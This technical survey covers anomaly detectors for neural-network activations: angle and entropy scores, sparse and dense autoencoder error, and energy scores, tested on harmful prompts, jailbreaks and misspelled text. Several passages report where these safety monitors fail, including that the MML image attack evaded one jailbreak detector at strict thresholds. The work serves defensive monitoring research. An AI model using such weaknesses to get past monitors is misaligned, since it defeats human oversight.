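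The argument depends on the assumption that whether a case is anomalous should not depend on how someone chose to describe it. An operator can reply that the description carries useful knowledge. A language model's activations may separate prompts whose differences matter for its task and group those whose differences do not, which can help a Gaussian fitted to them detect anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh accept that a representation can supply such knowledge, but they want the assumption stated and justified. They show that a good fit to normal data cannot guarantee success, not that density scores usually fail. Because each layer transforms the data nonlinearly, the choice of layer is part of any detector that scores activations this way.

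Rotating the coordinates, or multiplying them by fixed factors, leaves the density ranking unchanged. Likelihood ratios are unaffected by any invertible change of coordinates, because the same volume factor appears in both densities and cancels. However, to use a likelihood ratio, the operator must choose a background model, which amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like.

### The angle from the main direction of safe prompts

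*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) presents LatentBiopsy, a detector that applies a one-dimensional version of these ideas to language models. Llorente-Saguer built it from 200 safe prompts in Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

1. Record the residual stream at the last token of each safe prompt, at one chosen layer.
2. Find the direction c in which these activations vary most.
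3. Measure the angle θ between each activation and c, which ignores the activation's length.
4. Fit a Gaussian to the 200 angles, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.
5. Score a new prompt by the surprise of its angle under this Gaussian.

The ranking depends only on |θ − μ₀| / σ₀, which is the Mahalanobis distance in one dimension. An angle below μ₀ therefore ranks the same as one equally far above it. This mattered because harmful prompts shifted the angle in opposite directions in the two model families.

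| Model | Average angle, safe prompts | Standard deviation | Average angle, harmful prompts | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, chat version | 67° | 15° | 103° | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruct version | 101° | 10° | 75° | 2.4 |

The test included the base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated" versions of both models. Abliteration removes the direction in a model's activations that produces refusals. The AUROC for separating 520 harmful AdvBench prompts from 520 other Alpaca prompts was between 0.937 and 0.964. Abliteration changed it by less than 0.005, and using more than one direction lowered it by 0.033 to 0.063. The detector also perfectly separated AdvBench from XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Scoring took less than half a millisecond.

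The method is weaker at low false positive rates than its AUROC suggests. A harmful prompt typically lies only 2.3 or 2.4 standard deviations from the safe average, and some ordinary prompts lie further out. A threshold that catches 90% of the harmful prompts flags 7% to 13% of the safe ones, according to the published precision figures. Llorente-Saguer also chose the layer by its performance on the test prompts, though no layer was more than 0.08 worse than the best.

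The harmful prompts differed from the safe ones in format as well as intent. The harmful prompts' angles varied little, with a standard deviation of about 2° in most versions. Llorente-Saguer thought this was most likely because AdvBench prompts share a narrow template. The follow-up, Llorente-Saguer (2026), *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that all the AdvBench prompts ended in a full stop, while almost none of the Alpaca prompts and none of the XSTest prompts had any final punctuation. Final punctuation alone separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. LatentBiopsy reads the activation at the last token, and its description doesn't mention removing punctuation, so it may have largely been detecting full stops. That would also explain the perfect separation from XSTest.

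In the follow-up, Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation and tested 12 small models from four families. A similar score, the angle from the average safe activation, reached an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.77. The evaluation reversed the score whenever the AUROC fell below 0.5, which inflates these figures. The angle averaged 0.61 across the 12 models, compared with 0.64 for projecting the activations onto a random direction. At a false positive rate of 1%, the angle caught at most 1.2% of harmful prompts on any model, about as many as random flagging would catch.

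The follow-up took the highest value of each coordinate across all tokens instead of reading the last token, used a different reference direction and added two more collections of harmful prompts. The drop therefore cannot be attributed to punctuation alone. The angle also did much better in some tests, with an AUROC of 0.957 against XSTest on the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 model. Neither study reports how well prompt length alone would have done. Topic is also a possible shortcut, since AdvBench is about crime and abuse while Alpaca covers everyday tasks.

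The activations did contain usable information about harm. In the follow-up, a direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 safe examples reached an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. It still performed well on two collections of harmful prompts it had not been fitted to. But the difference between the average harmful and average safe activation was nearly perpendicular, at 82°, to the direction in which safe prompts varied most. The main variation among safe prompts is therefore a poor predictor of how harmful prompts will differ from them.

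### The trend of entropy across a prompt

Another 2026 detector measures the network's uncertainty while it reads a prompt. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, use a technique called the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to the activation at an earlier layer. The result is a provisional probability for every possible next token. Its entropy is

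H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The entropy is high when many tokens seem possible and low when one dominates. Four equally likely tokens give 1.39. One token with a probability of 97% and three with 1% each give 0.17.

The detector calculates H at every token of a prompt and scores the trend in the values. The simplest score, called monotonicity, is the share of steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down and the entropies are 6, 5, 5.5, 4 and 3, three of the four steps go down and the score is 0.75. Kendall's τ compares every pair of values instead of only neighbours. In this example, nine of the ten pairs fall and one rises, so τ is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8.

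The detector needs no training, but it is not a pure residual method, because it fits no model of normal prompts and the researchers used labelled examples to determine the typical harmful direction for each network. That direction was down for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and up for Gemma 7B.

They compared harmful prompts from AdvBench and two similar collections with harmless prompts from UltraChat and WildJailbreak. They then repeated the test with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which are close to harmful requests in wording and subject. One of these asks for a fictional biography of an identity thief. The table gives the average AUROC for monotonicity at a layer about two thirds of the way through each network.

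| Model | Against UltraChat and WildJailbreak | Against JailbreakBench's harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

With the closer comparison, harmless prompts tended to score higher than harmful ones on all three models. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. They present the work as a diagnosis of the signal rather than a finished detector. They describe the target as jailbreaks but did not check whether any of the prompts produced a harmful answer.

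Prompt length could produce such a trend without any difference in intent. Suppose entropy falls steadily over the first ten tokens, as the context builds up, and then moves up and down at random. In a prompt of ten tokens, entropy falls at all nine steps and monotonicity is 1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, it falls at about 104 of the 199 steps and monotonicity is 0.52. Short harmful requests would then score higher than long harmless ones, but about the same as short harmless ones. The published results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, because the researchers left comparisons with length, vocabulary and topic to future work.

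Their layer-by-layer results give another reason for caution. On Llama, the highest entropy in the prompt already had an average AUROC of 0.930 at layer 0. The network has hardly processed the text at that point, so the score must depend largely on which tokens the prompt contains and how many there are. Monotonicity reached 0.931 by layer 4 and only 0.941 at layer 22. If it relied on the model's deeper understanding of a request, it should improve more over those 18 layers.

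## Scoring an activation by autoencoder error

A Gaussian describes normal activations by their average and spread. A sparse autoencoder describes them as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, and whatever the sum leaves out can serve as an anomaly score. For an activation x, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

The encoder W and the offsets b turn the activation into a list z of feature strengths, and ReLU sets every negative strength to zero. Each column of the decoder D is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction x̂. The SAE error e and the simplest score based on it are

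e = x − x̂

score(x) = ‖e‖²

where ‖e‖² is the sum of the squared entries of e.

This score depends on both the size of the activation and how unusual it is. In the following invented example, activations have three numbers and the SAE has features for only the first two.

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared error divided by ‖x‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (2.9, 3.8, 0) | 0.05 | 0.002 |
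| (9, 12, 0) | (8.7, 11.4, 0) | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| (3, 4, 2) | (2.9, 3.8, 0) | 4.05 | 0.14 |

The second activation is the first one tripled. Its squared error is nine times larger, but its error relative to ‖x‖² is the same. The third activation has a component in a direction that no feature covers, and it stands out on both measures. Dividing by ‖x‖² removes the effect of the activation's length, but also hides any anomaly that changes only that length. For whole datasets, researchers often report a related figure, the variance explained, which is 1 minus the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. An SAE with no error explains 100%.

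### Settings that change the score

An SAE normally covers one layer, so the operator has to choose which. Suresh and colleagues recommend choosing it on held-out data and expect middle to late layers to work best. They trained SAEs on all eight layers of a small language model and used each to separate clean text from misspelled text. The layers agreed closely on which texts to flag, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.87 and 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement). But the misspelled text had errors in 80% of its words, and the choice of layer may matter more for subtler anomalies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier layers of an image classifier were better at separating textures and corrupted photographs from normal images, while the final layer was best for two other collections.

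The SAE's training data determine what counts as normal. Many public SAEs were not built as alarms, and their training data may contain the cases an operator wants to catch. The company Goodfire trained its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B on a million real chatbot conversations, which may well include jailbreak attempts. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, trained SAEs on a mix of chats and general text, with 1% of the data taken from research on misaligned models.

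Sparsity affects both the error and the number of active features. Suresh and colleagues train their SAEs to minimise

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths and λ is the price of using them. A high λ forces the SAE to use few features and leaves larger errors on all inputs, ordinary ones included. At the other extreme, *Methodological disaster zone* points out that an SAE with no pressure towards sparsity could learn to approximate an identity map, which copies its input. It would then leave hardly any error on anything, and the alarm would have nothing to measure.

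Some SAEs keep only the k strongest features for each activation instead of using the λ penalty, so the number of active features stays the same however strange the input is. Because Suresh and colleagues use that number in their score, they restricted their experiments to SAEs with the λ penalty.

Finally, the operator has to turn one score per token into one score per prompt. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, 95 with an error of 1 and five with an error of 9. The average is 1.4, barely above normal, while the maximum is 9. The average dilutes a short anomaly, as whole-prompt perplexity dilutes a gibberish suffix. The maximum preserves it but produces more false alarms on long prompts. If one ordinary token in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens triggers the alarm about 10% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens about 63% of the time. Scoring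 only the last token avoids both problems, but it can detect an earlier anomaly only if the last token's activation contains some trace of it.

### Anomalies missing from the training data

Researchers disagree about whether an SAE can detect anomalies. Some object that an SAE learns its dictionary from examples, so it will have no feature for an anomaly that never occurs in the training data. Others reply that the SAE should reconstruct such an anomaly poorly, as with the third activation in the example above, so an operator can detect it from the large error without having to identify it.

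The reply holds if the anomaly moves the activation in a direction that no combination of existing features can express. This condition is less certain to hold with a large dictionary. Goodfire's SAE has 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, so it may be able to rebuild a new kind of activation from an unusual mixture of existing features. The error would then stay small, and the anomaly would be visible only in which features were active or how many.

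Even a concept that occurs in the SAE's training data may not get its own feature. *domain specific saes* quotes an estimate by Anthropic that an SAE needs around a billion features before it has one for a concept found once in a billion tokens. A harmless but rare subject can therefore produce a large error even if it was in the training data. An SAE may also reconstruct an attack well if its training data contained many similar ones.

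A proposed alternative is to train the SAE on everything, including traffic that may contain attacks, and then use trusted examples to learn which features are normal. An attack could then activate a feature that trusted examples never activate. This method allows the training data to contain the anomaly, but Anthropic's estimate suggests that very rare attacks would still not get their own features.

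Upadhyaya and Sikdar provide some evidence on how much worse SAEs reconstruct activations from text unlike their training data. They trained an SAE for every layer of the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then compared reconstruction on 200 held-out samples of the training blend and on 500 Wikipedia documents. The table gives averages across layers.

| Model | Text | Variance explained | Active features per token |
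|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Training blend | 77.6% | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wikipedia | 75.9% | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Training blend | 86.8% | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wikipedia | 87.4% | 69.4 |

Reconstruction became slightly worse on Llama and slightly better on Qwen. Both changes are small compared with the differences between layers, which had a standard deviation of about 3 to 5 percentage points. The number of active features rose on both models. However, Wikipedia was a mild test, because nearly two thirds of the training blend came from the Pile, a text collection that includes Wikipedia articles. The result shows that a well-trained SAE can cope with a change of text source, which is encouraging for keeping false alarms low, but it doesn't show how the SAE would respond to an attack.

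SAE error can work as a safety signal under some conditions. Chen and colleagues fitted a version of this score to safe data alone, selecting features separately for each cluster of inputs, and it reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.92 on the five larger models they tested. But an SAE trained on short passages can reconstruct tokens badly just because they come late in a long text, so an operator should check the score against token position before treating a high value as suspicious.

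### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combined the reconstruction error and the active features in what they call the energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median error on the SAE's training data and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i was active. The first term is the scaled reconstruction error. The second is large when rare features are active.

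If features switched on and off independently, the logarithm in the second term, log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ), would be the surprise that a feature adds by being active. It is the difference between the surprise of an active feature, −log pᵢ, and that of an inactive one, −log(1 − pᵢ). Multiplying by zᵢ gives more weight to strong features, but the sum is then no longer a true surprise, because doubling a feature's strength doubles its contribution even if that strength is normal for the feature. A feature that is active more than half of the time has a negative logarithm and lowers the score.

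The following invented example sets s to 2.

| Part of the score | Familiar activation | Unfamiliar activation |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled error | 2 / 2 = 1.0 | 6 / 2 = 3.0 |
| Feature active on 10% of examples, strength 2 | 2 × log 9 = 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Feature active on 2% of examples, strength 1 | log 49 = 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Two features active on 0.1% of examples, strength 0.5 each | 0 | log 999 = 6.9 |
| Energy | 9.3 | 18.2 |

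The two rare features add more to the score than the tripled error does, although each is only weakly active.

### Typing errors, poetry and Shakespeare

It is hard to find text that was certainly not in a commercial language model's training data. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 entirely on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors. They then added errors to a chosen share of the words by swapping neighbouring letters, hitting an adjacent key or changing capitals. These changes don't alter the length of the text, and the model used one token per character, so a misspelled word had as many tokens as the correct one.

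The test used 50 stories with 50 random arrangements of errors. The number of distinct features active in a story rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. With an error in every word, the sixth layer had nearly 30% more active features than on clean text. Text length stayed constant, which matters because a longer text would normally activate more distinct features even without errors. Three more SAEs trained from different random starting points gave nearly identical distributions of the energy score.

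Suresh and colleagues compared the energy score with the Mahalanobis distance and entropy at separating clean stories from misspelled ones.

| Score | AUROC, errors in 20% of words | AUROC, errors in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did best at both levels, but only modestly better than the Mahalanobis distance. At the lower error rate, the scores hardly correlated with one another, so a combination might do better than any one alone. For the heavily misspelled text, a threshold two standard deviations above the training average caught 99.8% of the altered stories, with a false positive rate of 2.3%. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations lowered the false positive rate to 0.2% and the detection rate to 88.6%.

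An operator is unlikely to do as well in practice. Only a very narrow range of text was normal for the toy model, and most real misspelled messages contain far fewer errors than the altered text. On Llama 3.1 8B, putting errors into 80% of the words in the stories raised the average energy from 771.8 to 858.9, and the scores of clean and altered text overlapped more than on the toy model. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to Llama's larger and more varied training data, which probably included many typing errors.

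Changes of literary style also raised the toy model's score.

| Text | Average energy on the toy model |
|---|---|
| Training stories | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| Stories with errors in 50% of words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

Shakespeare scored higher than stories with half their words misspelled. This is reasonable for a measure of unfamiliarity, because the model was trained only on simple modern stories, but a safety alarm based on this score would have flagged Shakespeare before the misspelled stories.

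Since s is the median training error, the first term should be close to 1 for typical training text. If the average energy of that text is 527.9, nearly all of that energy must come from the active features, unless the calculation scaled the error differently. Suresh and colleagues say that the scaling makes the two parts comparable, but they don't report them separately. Anyone who builds an alarm on the energy score should report both parts, because a large change in reconstruction error could otherwise go unnoticed in the total.

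The score may be more useful for choosing training data. Suresh and colleagues trained the toy model further on misspelled stories. Training on high-energy stories gave a final loss over 3% lower than training on low-energy ones, and it reached the low-energy group's result in two thirds of the training steps. High energy thus identified text the model could still learn from, which is not necessarily dangerous text.

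### Jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B

Suresh and colleagues then looked for the same effect in jailbreaks. They sent 9,938 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks in ordinary language, to Llama 3.1 8B. A Gemini model graded each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a grade of 3 or more as a success. By that measure, 4,571 prompts (46%) succeeded. For every prompt, they recorded the last token's activation at layer 19 and passed it through Goodfire's SAE.

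Successful jailbreaks activated more of the 65,536 features than unsuccessful ones did. The difference was clearest among the 100 features most correlated with success, of which successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and unsuccessful ones 5.3. The comparison on those 100 is partly circular, since the researchers selected them for their link to success, but the comparison across all features does not depend on that selection.

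The signal was weak as a detector. Suresh and colleagues gave the number of additional active features, and nothing else, to a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the cases it treats as normal. It correctly classified 67.4% of the successful jailbreaks and 68.0% of the unsuccessful ones, or 67.8% overall. Labelling every prompt as unsuccessful would have been right 54% of the time. For comparison, Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier trained to recognise harmful prompts, flagged 48.3% of the jailbreak collection.

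The experiment included no ordinary prompts, so neither figure measures how many the detector would flag. Suresh and colleagues state that they wanted to understand why some jailbreaks work, not how jailbreaks differ from benign prompts. For the jailbreaks, they report only feature counts, not energy scores or reconstruction errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether SAE error can detect jailbreaks.

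It does show why a high count would be hard to interpret, since careless typing and an effective jailbreak can both raise it. With the same model, layer and SAE, typing errors in exam questions also increased the count, by up to 10.2% on a version of the exam designed to avoid questions the model might have memorised.

Suresh and colleagues also trained Llama so that its features on successful jailbreaks moved towards their average on unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 46% to 7%. The model's refusal rate on a standard test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones went from 3.5% to 3.0%. This is a promising defence, but it is only indirect evidence that jailbreaks work because they are unfamiliar. The training target was the average activation on prompts that Llama refuses, so the model may simply have learned to refuse more jailbreaks.

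A second application of the method supports that caution. The researchers moved Llama's features on error-filled speech transcripts towards those on clean text. Llama's question-answering accuracy rose from 49% to 58% on the transcripts, but also from 60% to 68% on the clean text. Since the clean text had no unfamiliar features to correct, some of the improvement must have come from something else, such as practice with the task.

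### A dense autoencoder for images and text

If only the reconstruction error matters, the autoencoder does not need to be sparse. A dense autoencoder passes its input through a narrow middle layer whose units can all be active at once. It has to discard some information, and after training on normal cases it should discard whatever was not needed to reconstruct them. It has no dictionary of readable features, but it is usually easier to train than a sparse autoencoder.

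*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage detector of this kind for models that accept both images and text.

1. At each layer, a linear classifier reads the activation at the last input token and outputs the probability that the request is unsafe.
2. A dense autoencoder, trained only on safe inputs, reconstructs the list of probabilities. The anomaly score is its squared error.

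The list has at most one number per layer, because the detector drops layers whose classifier is less than 90% accurate on validation data. The researchers trained the classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and plainly unsafe requests, and the autoencoder on 320 safe inputs. Neither stage used jailbreaks, but the first used labelled examples of harm, so the detector is a hybrid of a classifier and a residual method.

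The idea is that a jailbreak changes the model's final answer without removing every trace of the unsafe request from the earlier layers. On average, the layer classifiers gave jailbreaks a probability of being unsafe that fell between those for safe inputs and undisguised unsafe requests. An autoencoder that has learned only the pattern for safe inputs should reconstruct this intermediate pattern poorly.

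Liang and colleagues tested the detector on six kinds of attack. One of them, MML, hides the request as mirrored text in an image and supplies a scrambled list of the request's words.

| Model | Average AUROC, all attacks | Average caught at 1% false positives | AUROC on MML | MML caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.98 | 49% | 0.96 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.98 | 76% | 0.93 | 0% |
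| CogVLM | 0.97 | 72% | 0.88 | 0% |

On LLaVA, the average MML attack scored higher than 96% of safe inputs, but no MML attack scored above the strictest threshold, because a few safe inputs scored even higher. For example, a harmless request to write Python code for a figure like the one in an image scored higher than an MML attack. An attacker who knew about the detector could therefore use MML to avoid detection at that threshold.

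*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the method, gave a higher average AUROC of 0.9999 on all three models across five of the six attacks, but the newer figures are more credible.

The detector handled several kinds of harmless but unfamiliar input well. Liang and colleagues tested it on university-level questions about art, computer science and mathematics, subjects far from its training data. On LLaVA, these questions had average scores between 0.03 and 0.11, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary safe test inputs and 0.48 to 0.90 for the various attacks. This is probably due largely to the first stage, which reduces each layer to a single judgement about safety. A new subject therefore has little effect on the autoencoder's input unless the classifiers also score it as unsafe.

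Performance fell most when the researchers removed the layer classifiers and gave the autoencoder the raw activations of all layers. Raw activations may still contain a useful residual, because a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer produces 131,072 numbers per input, and 320 examples are very few for learning what is normal among them. Removing the autoencoder and flagging any input with an unusually high probability at one layer also lowered the average AUROC, to between 0.86 and 0.88. The autoencoder therefore contributes something, but its success depends on classifiers already trained to recognize harm. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Suresh and colleagues compared dense and sparse autoencoders on the same activations.

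### Scoring the features and discarding the error

Karmacharya and colleagues took the opposite approach with SAID, a detector for image classifiers. They trained SAEs on several layers of a classifier, and the detector checks whether the active features suit the class that the classifier has chosen. It never computes a reconstruction error, because they discarded the decoders after training.

For each class c and layer l, SAID stores the average feature vector μ of the training images. A new image with predicted class c gets the score

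s = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

averaged over the layers. This is the cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of features and ignores their overall strength. For example, the feature vector (2, 1, 0) has a similarity of 1 with (4, 2, 0), which has the same pattern at twice the strength, but only 0.2 with (0, 1, 2). A low similarity raises the alarm. If the classifier labels a picture "dog" while the features typical of dogs are mostly inactive, the score will be low even if the SAE could have rebuilt the activation perfectly.

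The researchers tested SAID on two classifiers of everyday photographs, a vision transformer and an older convolutional network called ResNet-50. They used eight collections with unfamiliar content, including animals, textures, handwritten digits and medical images. On the vision transformer, SAID reached a mean AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven competing methods, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. On ResNet-50, SAID's lead was smaller, at 0.896 to 0.893.

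SAID performed well below its average on SSB-Hard, the most difficult collection. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal images, it caught only 16.2% of SSB-Hard on the vision transformer, compared with 96.5% of the handwritten digits. Its AUROC on SSB-Hard was 0.726, equal to the best competitor's. Anomalies that closely resemble the reference data remain hard to detect, as with the bacteria that Ren and colleagues tested.

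Part of SAID's advantage comes from combining layers. Adding intermediate layers to the final one improved its AUROC on every collection. The same change helped a competing method even more, one that compares an image's activations with those of its nearest neighbours in the training data. SAID still had the better overall result, and it needs much less storage because it keeps one average per class and layer instead of a large set of training examples.

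The features can also help a person understand an alarm. Karmacharya and colleagues had a GPT model label each feature from the images that activated it most, then asked it whether the active features matched new images. The labels fitted familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, and the gap was larger in later layers. Such labels could show an operator that an image labelled "dog" had mostly activated features for something else, which a single error value would not show.

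Karmacharya and colleagues did not test reconstruction error as an alternative score, so their results don't show that discarding it was better. SAID would miss an anomaly that lies entirely outside the dictionary and leaves the usual features active, the case where reconstruction error should work best. They also tested SAID only on images, and it relies on a predicted class to choose the right average. A language model that answers open-ended questions has no such class, so a version for text would need a substitute, such as clusters of similar prompts.

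## Checking what autoencoder error contains

An alarm based on SAE error is reliable only if a large error means an unfamiliar activation and a small error means a familiar one. Either condition can fail. An SAE may reconstruct activations from ordinary text badly because it never learned some common features, and it may reconstruct an activation well from features that the network does not use.

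### Predictable errors on ordinary text

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the error on ordinary text follows a fixed pattern. They ran 300 passages from the Pile through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and applied public SAEs of many sizes and sparsity levels. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, because SAEs rebuild early tokens more easily. On 150,000 of the remaining 247,000 activations they fitted two linear predictions, and they tested both on the rest:

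‖e‖² ≈ aᵀx + constant

e ≈ Bx + constant

One prediction uses a weighted sum of the activation's entries to estimate the size of the error. It accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in size, depending on the model, layer and sparse autoencoder. A second prediction, of the whole error vector, accounted for 15% to 72% of the vector's variance.

The token's identity, the number of active features, the length of the activation and the model's loss each predicted the size of the error much less accurately than the full activation did. The exception was the first few layers, where the token's identity was the better predictor. In later layers, then, the error depends on the context and not just on the current token.

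Larger SAEs made smaller errors, but mostly on the same tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's squared error by a constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error well. Switching to a larger SAE should therefore lower the scores but leave much the same tokens at the top. For the same reason, if two SAEs of different sizes flag the same prompt, the two flags are not independent evidence.

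An SAE's squared error can be a linear function of the activation. Suppose the SAE lacks two features that point in perpendicular directions and have strengths of 2 and 3 whenever they are active. The squared error is 4 when only the first is active, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. Adding 2 times the activation's component along the first direction to 3 times its component along the second gives the same three values. We would therefore expect predictable errors if the SAE is missing many ordinary features that the network uses regularly.

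Much of the variation in an alarm's score on normal traffic is therefore a stable property of the context. The raw score behaves partly like a linear probe that nobody trained for safety. An operator can try to correct for this by scoring only the amount by which the actual error exceeds the predicted error.

The gain could be large. Suppose the squared error on normal traffic has a standard deviation of 10 and the linear prediction accounts for 90% of its variance. The excess has a standard deviation of √0.1 × 10 ≈ 3.2. An anomaly that adds 10 to the error raises the raw error by one standard deviation and the excess by 3.2 standard deviations. If both are normally distributed, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate catches about 9% of such anomalies using the raw error and 80% using the excess.

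However, this calculation assumes that the anomaly leaves the prediction unchanged. If the anomaly also moves the activation in a direction that raises the predicted error, subtracting the prediction removes part of the signal. Engels and colleagues studied only ordinary text and did not test detection, so an operator should compare both scores on held-out anomalies.

### Linear and nonlinear error

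Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that Bx predicts the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. To explain the difference, they divide the error into three sources:

e = missing features + dense part + introduced error

Missing features are directions that the network uses but the dictionary lacks. The dense part is anything in the activation that a few directions cannot express, such as noise. The introduced error comes from the SAE's mistakes in estimating the features it does have. They hypothesize that linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense part, and that nonlinear error consists mostly of introduced error.

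Several results fit the idea that linear error contains more missing features than nonlinear error does. In the middle layers, at a fixed sparsity, linear error shrank as the SAEs grew, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant, as expected if larger dictionaries add missing features but estimate them no more accurately. The researchers also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on linear error did modestly better. It left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on nonlinear error, and its features were about five percentage points more interpretable.

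They also tested the division on data whose contents they knew. They used an SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations, then added noise to imitate either the dense part or the introduced error. Their estimates of the two correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method failed a similar test on sums of random vectors, so it seems to depend on the structure of real SAE features.

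A concept that is absent from the data used to fit B can end up in either part of the error, because the regression had no examples of it to learn from. The division is more useful for diagnosing an SAE than for detecting novelty. A large linear error on normal traffic suggests that the dictionary lacks features it could have learned.

Training the SAE on text closer to the traffic may help. *Resurrecting the Salmon* compared SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose SAEs for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. The drawback for an alarm is that harmless non-clinical text may then score higher.

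### Effects of the error on the network's output

A large error is less worrying if later layers don't use what the SAE left out. Researchers test this by replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction and running the rest of the network. They measure how much the next-token probabilities change, usually with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

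Gurnee ran this test on GPT-2 small in 2024. For comparison, he replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from the original as the reconstruction. In the residual stream, the reconstructions disturbed the output about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to fall in the directions to which the network is most sensitive.

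In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim (2024) argued that the random points were too easy a comparison. A purely random change is spread evenly over all directions, including those in which real activations hardly vary, so most of it lands where the network hardly responds. They built two more realistic changes of the same length:

- the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations
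- the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data

Neither change involves the activation under test. An earlier baseline moved that activation towards another one, which partly erases it and so affects the output more.

On about two million tokens, the new baselines removed most of the gap. At layer 6, the reconstructions disturbed the output almost exactly as much as the covariance-matched changes. At other layers they disturbed it somewhat more or somewhat less, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

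SAE errors therefore do about as much damage as other realistic changes of the same size, which is still considerable. Consistent with this, Engels and colleagues found that when they added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B, the model's predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of the part restored. So the error contains information that the network uses, and an alarm that measures it detects more than noise.

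These results are all averages, and for one kind of SAE, the size of the error can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which researchers train to preserve the network's output instead of just the activation. These SAEs generally leave large reconstruction errors that barely affect the output. When the researchers moved activations further along the error direction, the output changed little up to a distance of about 50 and then changed sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. A squared-error alarm on such an SAE would report large residuals that mostly don't affect the output. An operator can check for this by recording the KL divergence alongside the size of the error, which requires running the later layers a second time.

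### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

A small error is also ambiguous. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an SAE that rebuilds activations well has found the features that produced them. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so they generated artificial activations. Each was a vector of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 features chosen at random from a list of 3,200. They made the task easier for the SAEs by matching the dictionary size (3,200) and the target number of active features (20) to the data.

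In the more realistic version of the test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each activation, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

When every feature was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types of SAE recovered almost none while still explaining about 67% of the variance. For one of those types, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned feature. But TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models, since TopK SAEs did no better than the other types in the tests on real activations described below.

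These gaps matter for an alarm because an attack or malfunction is likely to involve rare features. They also weaken the energy score because its second term can respond to a rare feature only if the dictionary contains it.

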